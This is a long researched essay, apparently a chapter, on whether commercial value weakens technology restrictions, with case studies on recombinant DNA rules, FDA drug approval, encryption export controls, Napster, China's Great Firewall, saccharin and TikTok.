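Susan Wright, a historian of science, argues that commercial interests played a large part in the relaxation. Her book *Molecular Politics* dates the first move toward dismantling the controls to 1979 and examines the influence of industry as well as universities. If the relaxation began then, the commercial explanation looks strong, because Genentech had shown that bacteria could make insulin, Lilly wanted to manufacture it, and most of the controls disappeared within three years. Drug companies had also been asking for changes since 1976, and Fredrickson met their representatives before he issued the guidelines and while he was revising them.

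But NIH had already made the most important decision by 1979. RAC published its looser draft in September 1977, a year before the insulin announcement. The order of the later changes is also hard to explain by commercial pressure alone. NIH first relaxed the rules for routine laboratory work with K-12, and manufacturers still needed permission to exceed 10 liters in 1981. If companies had been directing the process, they would presumably have started with the limit that affected them most. This isn't conclusive, because companies also did laboratory research with K-12, and NIH was willing to grant exceptions to the limit.

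New evidence about the risks fits the early timing better. In June 1977, infectious disease experts at an NIH meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the feared conversion of K-12 into an epidemic germ was not a serious hazard. RAC published its draft three months later. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had asked for tighter restrictions in 1974 and promised to stop some of his own experiments, but he had since tested K-12 himself and written to Fredrickson that using it posed no danger to people. His reversal is more persuasive than reassurance from someone who had always opposed the rules.

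However, RAC began its revision five months before Falmouth, so the meeting can't have prompted it. The findings about K-12 were also weak evidence about other bacteria. Sheldon Krimsky, who studied the controversy and served on the Cambridge residents' board, was among those who doubted that the science alone justified such a broad change in policy.

The best-known experiments on the risks came too late to influence the first revision. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, of NIH, planned to put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into E. coli K-12 and see whether the bacteria would infect mice. An opponent sued to stop the study, and a federal court did not reject the request until March 1978. Rowe and Martin published their results in 1979, after the revised guidelines had taken effect. The bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not infect the mice. This result was reassuring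 and may have made the later revisions easier to defend, but the experiments tested only one virus in one bacterial strain.

Scientists' lobbying best explains why Congress passed no law. In February 1977 NIH invited leading scientists to read parts of the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties, and many who had been indifferent soon took an interest. They and their professional societies appealed to Congress and circulated favorable research on the risks, some of it still in draft. Inside NIH, researchers complained about having to get approval for every change to a project. But scientists' influence had limits, and RAC rejected Baltimore and Campbell's proposal to make the rules voluntary.

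These explanations overlap. Researchers who wanted to continue their work used the new evidence to argue for weaker rules, and their interests became harder to distinguish from commercial ones as the industry grew. Boyer was both a leading researcher and a founder of Genentech, and Stanford and the University of California held a patent on one of the main methods of combining DNA. The rules were also easier to relax because NIH, the agency in charge, was reluctant to regulate. It existed to promote biomedical research, and Fredrickson said publicly in June 1980 that it must avoid becoming a regulator. In terms of the earlier lobbying model, modest pressure could greatly raise the chance of repeal.

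Most plausibly, researchers' impatience and the evidence about K-12 led to the first revision, the lack of a procedure delayed it, and commercial interest added pressure for the revisions of 1980 to 1982. Other industrial countries loosened their rules at about the same time, but that doesn't show whether the evidence or commercial interest mattered more, since those countries had the same evidence and also worried about losing business to competitors. It is also unknown whether the industry could have weakened the rules if an engineered organism had made people ill. The case is a weak test of whether money can overcome a restriction that people still believe they need, because the technology became more valuable just as experts were concluding that it was safer than they had feared.

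### What remained in force

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the RAC, estimated in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee had delayed research by at most two or three years.

Institutions with NIH funding still had to follow the guidelines after 1982, and local biosafety committees took over most of the oversight. NIH was also willing to punish serious violations. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without permission to treat two patients with recombinant DNA, one in Israel and one in Italy. NIH penalized him on his existing grants and made it harder for him to win new ones for three years.

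Controls lasted longest on uses that still worried people. According to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, concerns about releasing engineered organisms and about human gene therapy persisted after the early fears of laboratory research had largely subsided. In the 1980s, RAC agreed to review gene therapy proposals case by case, and the first authorized trial of gene therapy as a treatment did not begin until 1990.

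The insulin also had to pass the ordinary tests for a medicine. The FDA required a new application for any drug made with recombinant DNA, even if the substance was identical to one already on sale. The guidelines that NIH published in the Federal Register (1994) still had a section on voluntary compliance by companies, and NIH was still amending the guidelines in 2019.

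## Medicines: patients' demand changed the speed of approval but not the requirement

Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that a new medicine works before they may sell it. Patients and companies won faster reviews, more reviewers and access to some drugs before approval, but the requirement remains. If commercial value decided how long restrictions last, this one should have ended early, because sick people want medicines badly and patents let firms keep much of what buyers pay.

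### The law that followed thalidomide

Thalidomide is a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. It harms fetuses and caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. It did not go on sale in the United States at the time. Global Health NOW reports that Frances Kelsey, an FDA official, distrusted the safety data and kept asking for more until the applicant withdrew.

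Many Americans took the drug anyway. A 1938 law required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, but left experimental use almost unsupervised. The political scientist David Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that some 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on drug companies that charged high prices for products of doubtful value. Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, think these hearings would almost certainly have produced no law without thalidomide. They also point out that the new requirements would not have prevented such a disaster. The main one concerned efficacy, meaning whether a drug does what its maker claims, and thalidomide worked well as a sedative.

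Under the old law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object in time. The 1962 amendments ended this automatic approval. They also made companies support their claims with "adequate and well-controlled investigations" and submit their plans to the FDA before testing a drug on people. The drug company Parke-Davis sent the FDA 27 pages about one product in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for an anesthetic in 1968.

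### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what the amendments had done for patients. He counted drugs that contained a chemical nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 such drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman estimated how many new drugs there would have been without the amendments by fitting an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. The equation related the number of new drugs to the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors, and the stock of drugs already developed. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number was about 25 a year lower, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

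Patients would have lost nothing if the missing drugs had been useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been misleading doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have dropped after doctors had used it for a few years, but it hardly dropped. He also used the American Medical Association's evaluations to make the longest list he could of drugs that were ineffective or no better than cheaper ones. The list included 16 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 and 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970.

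He concluded that the law cost consumers $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from missing drugs, and another $50 million because of weaker price competition. Even on pessimistic assumptions about doctors, the law saved consumers no more than $100 million to $150 million that they would have wasted on ineffective drugs. The net effect was like a 5 to 10 percent tax on Americans' drug spending.

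The FDA rejected this at Senate hearings in 1973. Its officials said the number of truly important new drugs had been steady for 22 years, although that count depends heavily on who decides which drugs are important. Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that Peltzman name one valuable drug Americans lacked. Peltzman declined, saying he was not a pharmacologist and that his estimate also covered drugs that companies had never developed.

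Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas raised a more serious objection in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Peltzman's equation explained new drugs by demand and left out factors that might have made them harder to supply, so it attributed the effects of anything else that changed after 1962 to the law. Researchers might already have made the easiest discoveries. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law, and better safety tests might have raised costs.

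### The drug lag

Grabowski and colleagues used Britain to separate these causes. Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963 but required formal proof of efficacy only from 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The economists assumed that regulation had caused none of the British decline, which probably made their estimate for the United States too low. They still found that regulation had multiplied the cost of a new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3. The comparison is rough because the British figures start only two years before the American law, but it suggests that the amendments caused a slowdown, though a smaller one than Peltzman claimed.

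William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available to patients in Britain and the United States. Between 1962 and 1971, the number of new drugs that became available only in Britain was nearly four times the number that became available only in the United States. Critics called this gap the drug lag. Econlib, an economics reference site, cites Wardell's estimate that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because they had to use less safe drugs while a safer sleeping pill was available in Britain. The gap continued into the 1980s. *The drug lag* (1989) found that between 1977 and 1987, Britain was first to introduce 114 drugs and the United States was first to introduce 41.

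The FDA responded to such criticism by working faster. It had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, largely because one sceptical official could block them. Its managers reorganized the work. In 1974 the head of its drug bureau conceded that the legal standards inevitably caused any lag in approving important drugs, but he opposed repeal. California's delegates to the American Medical Association had proposed in 1973 that it seek repeal of the amendments, but the association passed much milder resolutions.

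Peltzman was puzzled that he could find no group that gained from the law, yet saw no sign that political demand for it was weakening. This fits poorly with Becker's model, in which a rule that causes large losses and benefits nobody should lose support. Seidman argues that the law keeps its support because a harmful drug has visible victims who can testify to Congress, whereas few people know that they are dying for lack of an unapproved drug. An FDA commissioner said in 1974 that his staff could find no congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug.

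### AIDS patients and faster approval

People with AIDS knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for. Many were young men from communities that already had political organizations, and most expected to die within a few years. In March 1987 the FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, after a review of less than four months. That month activists in New York founded ACT UP, which demanded faster approval and protested against AZT's price of up to $10,000 a year. In October 1988, more than 1,000 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Others formed buyers' clubs to import unapproved drugs, and in 1988 the FDA agreed to let patients bring in small amounts for their own use.

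The FDA also expanded access to drugs still in trials. A 1987 rule let patients with a serious disease and no good alternative receive an experimental drug outside a trial. This exemption helped patients more than companies. According to Econlib, manufacturers could charge only enough to recover their costs, so they had little reason to supply the drugs.

Accelerated approval, which the FDA made a formal rule in 1992, let companies sell drugs for serious diseases sooner. A company could win approval by showing that a drug affected a measurement likely to predict a benefit, such as a count of immune cells, before showing that patients lived longer. It then had to confirm the benefit in further trials, and the FDA could withdraw approval if the company failed to do so. This process can take years. The FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A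 later trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023.

Also in 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies agreed to pay fees when they applied for approval, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers and promised to meet deadlines. According to Grabowski and colleagues, the average review had lengthened from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Reviews still took about two years in the early 1990s, but only about one year by the end of the decade. The FDA approved some AIDS drugs much faster, including indinavir, which took 42 days in 1996.

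Activists share the credit for faster approval with drug companies, which had complained about delays for decades. Every month of review uses up part of a drug's patent, so companies had their own reasons to want speed. But dying patients could argue for it in public more persuasively than a company could. The industry also chose to pay for faster FDA reviews, which is hard to explain if its main aim was to end the approval requirement.

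### Thalidomide's return

In the 1970s an FDA lawyer told Seidman, "If thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market today." He was nearly right. A doctor in Jerusalem had found in 1964 that the drug relieved a painful complication of leprosy. By the mid-1990s, American buyers' clubs were supplying it to people with AIDS, who hoped it would stop their severe weight loss.

In July 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for the leprosy complication, on condition that its maker, Celgene, run a strict distribution program. Only registered doctors could prescribe the drug, and only registered pharmacies could dispense it, four weeks' supply at a time. Women who might become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests and use two methods of contraception.

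Few Americans have leprosy, but doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions. In 1999 researchers in Arkansas reported that thalidomide had helped about a third of 84 patients with advanced multiple myeloma, a cancer of the blood and bone marrow. Celgene developed a related drug, lenalidomide, which the FDA approved in 2005 under controls similar to thalidomide's. Sales of lenalidomide reached $12.8 billion in 2021.

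Those sales show that a drug can earn a great deal of money under tight restrictions. The restrictions may even have helped Celgene. Generic drug makers accused the company of using its distribution programs as an excuse to refuse them the samples they needed to develop cheaper copies. But the sales can't explain why the FDA let thalidomide back on the market, since nobody in 1998 could have counted on them.

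### Changes to drug approval in 2025 and 2026

Recent governments have mostly tried to speed up the system and add exceptions to it. A 2018 federal law, the Right to Try Act, lets people with life-threatening illnesses take some experimental drugs without the FDA's permission, but the manufacturer must agree, and few patients have used it. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that would cut reviews from 10–12 months to 1–2 months for drugs that served national priorities. By November 2026 it had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). Drugs with vouchers had to meet the same legal standards of safety and efficacy as other drugs.

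The FDA awarded no new vouchers after its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the program, although the health department says it continues. After a presidential order in April 2026, three companies developing psychedelic drugs for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder had also received vouchers, but the FDA had approved none of these drugs by mid-November.

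The government later launched Operation Trialblazer to speed up drug research, at a time when the United States was losing ground to China in clinical trials (Bilodeau, 2026, *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*). On October 14, 2026, the FDA also announced a plan for more flexible reviews of treatments for rare diseases (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

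The speed of approval is easier to lose than the requirement to prove efficacy, because speed depends on staff and leadership, while removing the requirement would take an act of Congress. The FDA had more than 1,000 vacancies in November (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*) and only an acting commissioner at the start of December (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

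### Did demand defeat the restriction?

There is a good case that the restriction on new drugs has loosened. Patients care about when a drug arrives, and reviews that once took more than two years now usually take about one. American patients now get many new drugs before British patients do. The requirement itself has also become easier to meet, through accelerated approval and a 1997 law that lets the FDA accept one good trial with supporting evidence, where it had usually asked for two. Most of these changes are not visible in the text of the 1962 amendments.

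But review begins only after companies have tested a drug in people, which typically takes six years or more. They do much of that testing because they must prove that the drug works, and faster reviews leave most of that time unchanged. The requirement to prove that drugs work has survived even though Americans now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on prescription drugs, which is evidence against the claim that high commercial value makes lasting restrictions practically impossible.

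The case is still not a full test of that claim, because the industry never tried hard to abolish the requirement. A company with a promising drug gains more from quick approval of that drug than from a repeal that would also let competitors sell worse drugs. Approval may even make a drug more valuable, since official certification could raise demand by giving doctors a reason to trust it. Peltzman considered this possibility but found no corresponding rise in the number of new drugs introduced.

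The requirement's survival is better evidence about rules that allow a product to be sold once it passes a test than about outright bans. Drug companies could spend money on trials and fees and expect some of their products to reach the market. Under a ban, they could have sold legally at home only by getting the ban changed.

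## The internet and encryption: demand that went around the rules

Drug companies could not get around the FDA, because they needed its approval to sell anything. People who wanted restricted software or music in the 1990s could often copy a file from a stranger in another country without anyone's approval. This weakened US export controls on encryption and record companies' efforts to stop file sharing. But online demand doesn't always defeat a restriction. China began blocking foreign websites more than twenty years ago, and most people there still don't use the blocked sites.

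### The research network's ban on commercial traffic

In 1985 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, set up a network called NSFNET. It gave university researchers access to five supercomputer sites (Kende, 2015, *Happy Birthday, Backbone*). Its backbone, the long-distance part that joined regional networks, was for research and education only. Under the policy that NSF (1992) published in June 1992, a company's scientists could use the backbone to discuss research with a professor, but the policy prohibited advertising of any kind, extensive personal business, and most for-profit uses, such as selling shoes.

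*Commercialization of the Internet* (Kahin, 1990) summarizes a March 1990 workshop at Harvard sponsored by NSF and a congressional agency. Use of the backbone was rising by at least 15 to 20 percent a month, and commercial services regularly asked for access. Because the ban covered only the backbone, providers such as PSI and UUNET could build their own long-distance networks and carry business traffic on those. This was a kind of relocation, to another network instead of another country. By January 1994, according to *The Economics of the Internet*, three for-profit backbones were operating alongside NSFNET. NSF shut down its own backbone on April 30, 1995, about seven years after the first draft of the policy took effect.

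NSF intended its ban on commercial backbone traffic to encourage private networks, so their growth was not a victory of demand over regulation. In a May 1989 plan, federal officials already expected industry to "supplant the government" in supplying network services. The Internet Society's *A Brief History of the Internet* (1997) describes the growth of private networks as the "predictable (and intended)" result of the ban. NSF encouraged regional networks to find commercial customers but kept those customers' traffic off the backbone, so someone had to build other networks to carry it. If NSF had let businesses use its free backbone, private investors would have had less reason to build their own.

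NSF also seems to have enforced the ban loosely. People who remember the period disagree about when the ban ended. In the mailing-list discussion *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, Grudin (2015) recalled visiting a California research institute in 1993 and hearing that commercial traffic had begun because enforcement was lax. An NSF web page quoted in the same discussion dates the change to March 1991, but the June 1992 policy still prohibited for-profit use. John Curran, another participant, pointed to a small wording change in June 1990 that he thought had let providers sign up customers without asking about their research.

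The money the internet later earned can't explain NSF's decision, because few people expected it. Greenstein (2001), in *Commercialization of the Internet*, writes that most observers in 1992 were cautious about whether a network built for academics would suit businesses. A university's modem pool turned out to need little more than a billing system to become a simple commercial service. By 1997, companies selling internet access had revenues of roughly $3 billion to $5 billion a year.

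### Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, so longer keys are safer. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about 10 billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

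The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, partly because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but needed a license to export it. In the mid-1990s Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used more than 100 computers to find the key to a message encrypted by the export version, which took him eight days. Foreign banks and online shops wanted stronger encryption, and American software companies wanted to sell it to them.

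The first people to get around the controls were not trying to make money. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that encrypted email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had broken the export law, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. The controls did not cover printed books, so his supporters later published the program's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it into computers. Programmers abroad also wrote their own encryption software. In Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson produced SSLeay, a free library for adding strong encryption to other products.

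Officials relaxed the controls in stages. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list of weapons to the Commerce Department's list of ordinary goods with military uses. But the bureau also imposed new national security and foreign policy controls at the same time. In December 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to lift controls on some weaker products, including mass-market software with keys of up to 64 bits.

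The main change came in January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other non-government users. Seven countries remained off limits, including Iran, Cuba and North Korea (USIA, 2000). In October another rule, also called *Revisions to Encryption Items*, removed the distinction between government and other customers for the European Union and eight more countries.

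Commercial interests were clearly involved in this last stage. IBM, Microsoft, Sun Microsystems, Hewlett-Packard and Citigroup all commented on the bureau's encryption rules. They had a strong argument, since foreign customers who could not buy American encryption could get it elsewhere, so the controls cost American firms sales without keeping the technology from anyone. Courts may also have influenced the government. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the restrictions on publishing encryption source code violated the right to free speech.

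Even so, the controls lasted more than eight years after Zimmermann released PGP, and they probably had some effect. Anyone determined to encrypt email could find a way, but most people used whatever browser they were given, and outside the United States that browser often had weak encryption.

### Napster and its successors

When Napster opened in 1999, copyright law already prohibited distributing recorded music without permission. *Gimme Some Music*, an article from the New York law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman, explains that Napster's servers showed each user which other users had a song, and the song then went directly from one person's hard drive to another's. By February 2001, Napster had more than 26 million users, according to the technology blogger Farquhar. They paid nothing, and Napster had almost no revenue.

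Record companies sued Napster, which argued that its users were sampling songs before buying them or getting access to music they already owned, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* A federal appeals court rejected these arguments in February 2001. It also refused to set up a payment system that would have compensated the record companies and let Napster continue, as *The death spiral of Napster begins* recounts. Napster then told the trial court that it could block 99.4 percent of the infringing files identified to it. The court demanded that infringement fall to zero, and Napster shut down its network in July 2001.

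The ruling shut down Napster but did little to stop file sharing. Napster was vulnerable because every search went through its servers. Gnutella, which already existed, had no central index, so a court couldn't stop it by ordering one server shut down. Kazaa became popular soon afterwards. Its owner was registered in Vanuatu and managed from Australia, which made it harder to sue. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that companies could be liable if they promoted software as a way to infringe copyright, but by then people could share files with BitTorrent, a free program that didn't depend on any one company.

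Much of the demand eventually moved to legal services. Apple opened its iTunes Store in 2003 and sold songs for 99 cents, and Spotify began offering licensed streaming in Europe in 2008. Neither needed a change in the law, because the record companies gave them permission. The restriction is still in force more than two decades after Napster closed, but it delayed convenient online music by only a few years.

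### China's blocking of foreign services

China's Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, has operated since 2003. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, report that when they ran an experiment in Beijing, it blocked 12 of the world's 100 most visited websites, including Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Many people get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides from the censors which site a user is visiting. VPNs were cheap, at no more than $25 a month, and a black market still sells similar services for about $2 to $26.

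Yet few people seem to use them. Batke and Edelson, in *IV. Evading the Locknet*, cite estimates that about 30 percent of China's internet users had such tools in 2015 and 2018, but only about 3 percent in 2022. They attribute the apparent fall mainly to a crackdown that began in 2017. The comparison is shaky, because Chen and Yang cite a 2010 study that already put the share who regularly bought such tools at about 3 percent. The evidence of a fall is firmer for one provider, Lantern, whose monthly users in China fell from more than 4 million at the start of 2023 to fewer than half a million two years later.

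*Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) estimates VPN use in Xinjiang from the leaked documents of a Chinese surveillance company that had monitored internet traffic there. Between January and July 2023, only about 4 percent of the traffic crossing the region's borders went to or from another country. About 48,000 internet addresses connected to Google on an average day. After allowing for missing data, the researchers estimated that at least 100,000 people, or 0.4 percent of the population, used a VPN each day, and judged the true share to be in the low single digits.

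Both limits are uncertain. Many of the connections to Google probably failed, and 4 percent of traffic could come from more than 4 percent of people. Xinjiang is also the most heavily policed region in China, and authorities have sent residents to detention camps for having foreign apps on their phones. Batke and Edelson think that even if usage were two or three times as high elsewhere, it would still be below 10 percent.

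Domestic companies are a large part of the explanation. People in China can search with Baidu, send messages on WeChat and watch videos on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. In Xinjiang the five most popular domestic apps had 25 times as many users as the top five foreign ones and carried 1,000 times as much data. One VPN user tried to move a family chat to Signal, a foreign messaging app, but gave up because the rest of the family's conversations were on WeChat.

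The government has also reduced opposition from businesses by letting them use approved VPNs, which it can monitor. Foreign companies and exporters might otherwise have been the most powerful critics of the block.

Chen and Yang's experiment suggests that long-term censorship also reduces demand. They studied 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them free tools to bypass the block for 18 months. Nearly half never used the tools, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked news sites. But when the researchers gave some students small rewards over four months for reading foreign news, those students kept reading after the rewards stopped, and about 23 percent of the newly exposed later paid for access themselves. Demand for services other than news may be higher. When WhatsApp briefly became easier to reach in Xinjiang in mid-2023, the number of users there rose by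 several orders of magnitude within weeks.

The block shows no sign of ending. Chinascope's *Documents on China's Crackdown on Cross-Border Internet Access and VPN Use* (2026) describes leaked or reported documents about a stricter campaign that began in April 2026. Since September, universities, hospitals and government offices have tightened their own controls, according to China Digital Times' *【立此存照】“使用即违法”* (2026).

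### Profit and easy copying

PGP and the successors to Napster spread for similar reasons. Copying the software cost almost nothing, its suppliers lived in many countries, and users could install it without anyone's permission. These conditions would have helped it spread even if nobody had expected to make money. Therefore, not every rule that failed online is evidence that commercial value weakens restrictions.

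The cases can partly separate the two influences if we treat free and commercial encryption as different products.

| Product | Could sellers expect large profits? | Could users easily copy it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial internet access | Uncertain at first | No, it needed lines and equipment | NSF let private networks replace its own |
| Free encryption software | No | Yes | It spread abroad while the controls remained |
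| Commercial encryption | Yes | Yes | The government lifted most controls in 2000 |
| Unlicensed music | Little | Yes | Sharing continued, but it is still illegal |
| Foreign services in China | Yes | No, they needed a connection to foreign servers | The block has lasted |

Unlicensed music is the most informative case. Most of the money was on the side of the restriction, since record companies had US sales of more than $14 billion in 1999, but people shared songs anyway. Free encryption also spread without a profitable industry behind it. People badly wanted both products, and easy copying let them evade the restrictions even though nearly all the value went to users rather than sellers.

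Profit seems to have mattered more for changing the law. American software companies stood to make large profits from exporting encryption, so they campaigned for the right to do it and got most of what they wanted. Nobody with comparable resources campaigned to legalize free music, and it stayed illegal. But the encryption case alone can't show that profit changed the law, because foreigners could also copy the software, which made the controls look pointless.

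China shows that high commercial value may do little to help a product get past restrictions when users can't copy it. A person can copy a VPN program, but not Google's search engine, which runs on servers abroad that users must reach through a network the government controls. This is some evidence that profitable technologies don't always get past restrictions. It is weaker evidence that a country can do without a valuable technology, because China let domestic companies offer search engines, social media and online video under censorship.

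## Expected profits and existing users: two different sources of resistance

Expected and realized value bring different people into a dispute. The prospect of profit motivates founders, investors, and governments that hope for jobs or exports. Once a product is on sale, its users, makers and suppliers also have something to lose. Americans who drank diet soda in 1977 or watched TikTok videos in January 2025 knew what a ban would take from them, while many people in China have never used Google and so have little reason to miss it. American politicians kept saccharin and TikTok available to people who already used them. Several US states, however, have banned cultivated meat, which had attracted billions of dollars from investors but hardly any customers.

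### What a promise can do

Before a new technology works, its developers have to persuade others to pay for it. Sociologists of expectations study how they do this. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations matter most before a product has shown its value, when developers still need investors to keep paying. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduces a journal issue on the subject.

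Harro van Lente has described how a promise about a technology can turn into a requirement to develop it. Suppose a founder tells investors that a technology will transform an industry. Some invest, rival firms start similar projects so as not to fall behind, and a government sets up a research program because other governments have them. An official who then proposes a restriction must explain why the country should drop out of the race, even though nobody has sold anything yet. In his review *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, van Lente points out that people in science and technology constantly make such predictions informally, as well as in official forecasts.

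Promises are easy to make, and many fail. The Expectations Network's *About the network*, a page by scholars who have worked together since 2002, states that early hype often far exceeds the eventual results. Makers of supersonic airliners, for example, forecast many more sales than they achieved.

The value of future profits also depends on how likely people think they are. In the earlier lobbying example, an income of $500 million a year was worth $5 billion today. Suppose a firm hopes for the same income, but starting ten years later and with only a one in five chance of getting it. A ban would cost this firm about $390 million. If its investors came to think the chance was four in five, that figure would rise to about $1.5 billion, and it would fall again if they lost confidence.

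People who would suffer if a promise came true also hear it. When a founder predicts that a new product will take over a market, investors may buy shares, but the companies that now supply that market may start lobbying for a ban.

### Why it is harder to take a product away

*Loss aversion* is people's tendency to mind losing something more than they would enjoy gaining it. In an experiment published in 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some participants coffee mugs and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. They asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with cash, but the owners typically valued the mug at about $7 and the others at about $3. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler later eliminated a similar gap by training participants in the procedure, and economists still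 disagree about how much of the gap comes from ownership itself.

If people feel the same way about products as about mugs, they will resent a ban more when it takes away something they already use than when it keeps out something new. But loss aversion alone is probably too weak to explain much political behavior. Few consumers would organize a campaign over the $95 a year in the earlier example, or even over twice that amount.

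Practical differences may matter more. Existing users know who they are and what the product is worth to them, and the company that serves them can ask them to complain. Some have built a business around the product. The company's workers and suppliers have jobs and contracts that a legislator can count. A product that is not yet on sale has no such defenders, so a government that bans it at that stage meets less opposition than one that waits.

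### Saccharin

In March 1977 the FDA proposed banning the artificial sweetener saccharin. A Canadian study had found bladder cancers in rats that ate large doses, and the 1958 Delaney clause prohibited any food additive shown to cause cancer in people or animals. The FDA had already banned a rival sweetener, cyclamate, in 1969. Most sweetened diet foods and soft drinks had relied heavily on saccharin since then, according to Resources' *Slim Prospects for Saccharin*. Manufacturers had no other calorie-free sweetener.

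Park (1977), in *Sack Saccharin*, put American saccharin consumption at 5 million pounds a year, about as sweet as 7 pounds of sugar per person. The food and drink industries objected to the ban, and so did many consumers. More than 100 members of Congress soon supported bills to reverse it, even though the FDA estimated that saccharin could cause 1,200 cases of bladder cancer a year.

Nobody could say who those 1,200 patients would be, while the people who would lose saccharin were already using it. Seidman's point about visible victims therefore worked against the FDA this time.

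In April the FDA offered to allow saccharin as tablets or powder but not in prepared foods and drinks, according to American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine*. This did not satisfy Congress, which in November passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977), suspending the ban for 18 months and requiring warning labels and further research. Congress repeatedly renewed the suspension, and the FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991. Congress repealed the warning label requirement in 2000, after the National Toxicology Program had removed saccharin from its list of carcinogens, according to Food Engineering's *Congress Clears Saccharin*.

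Congress acted in 1977, before scientists concluded that the results in rats did not apply to people, so that conclusion can't explain its decision. But many people already doubted the danger, partly because a person would have had to drink about 800 diet sodas a day to match the rats' dose. They might have accepted the ban if the evidence had frightened them more, however much they liked diet soda.

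Many Americans used cyclamate when the FDA banned it, also because of cancer in laboratory animals. That ban still stands, but cyclamate's users could switch to saccharin.

### TikTok

In April 2024 a new US law gave ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, until January 19, 2025 to sell the app's American business. If it didn't, app stores and hosting companies would face heavy fines for carrying the app after that date. Supporters of the law feared that the Chinese government could collect data on Americans or influence what they watched.

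TikTok had about 170 million American users. In March 2024 it used the app to urge them to call their representatives, and many did. The House of Representatives still passed the bill, which would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, within a week, by 352 votes to 65. Its members may have worried less about angry users because they expected ByteDance to sell, which would let users keep the app.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025. TikTok went offline the following night but returned within a day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until mid-February, so for almost four weeks people who already had TikTok could use it, but most new users could not install it.

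Trump postponed enforcement of the TikTok divestiture law five times in 2025, although it allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was under way. That December, TikTok signed an agreement for a US joint venture with investors including Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX (NewsRadio 910 WLTP, *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture*, 2025). Oracle already stored the app's American data, so the deal made one of TikTok's suppliers a part owner.

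The deal closed in January 2026, and the app now operates legally. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, and users kept the same app, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026). The law treats a company as foreign-controlled if a Chinese owner holds 20 percent or more, so the investors in effect restructured the business to fall outside the rule. In August 2026 the White House ended its ban on TikTok on federal devices, as PYMNTS's *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership* (2026) reported.

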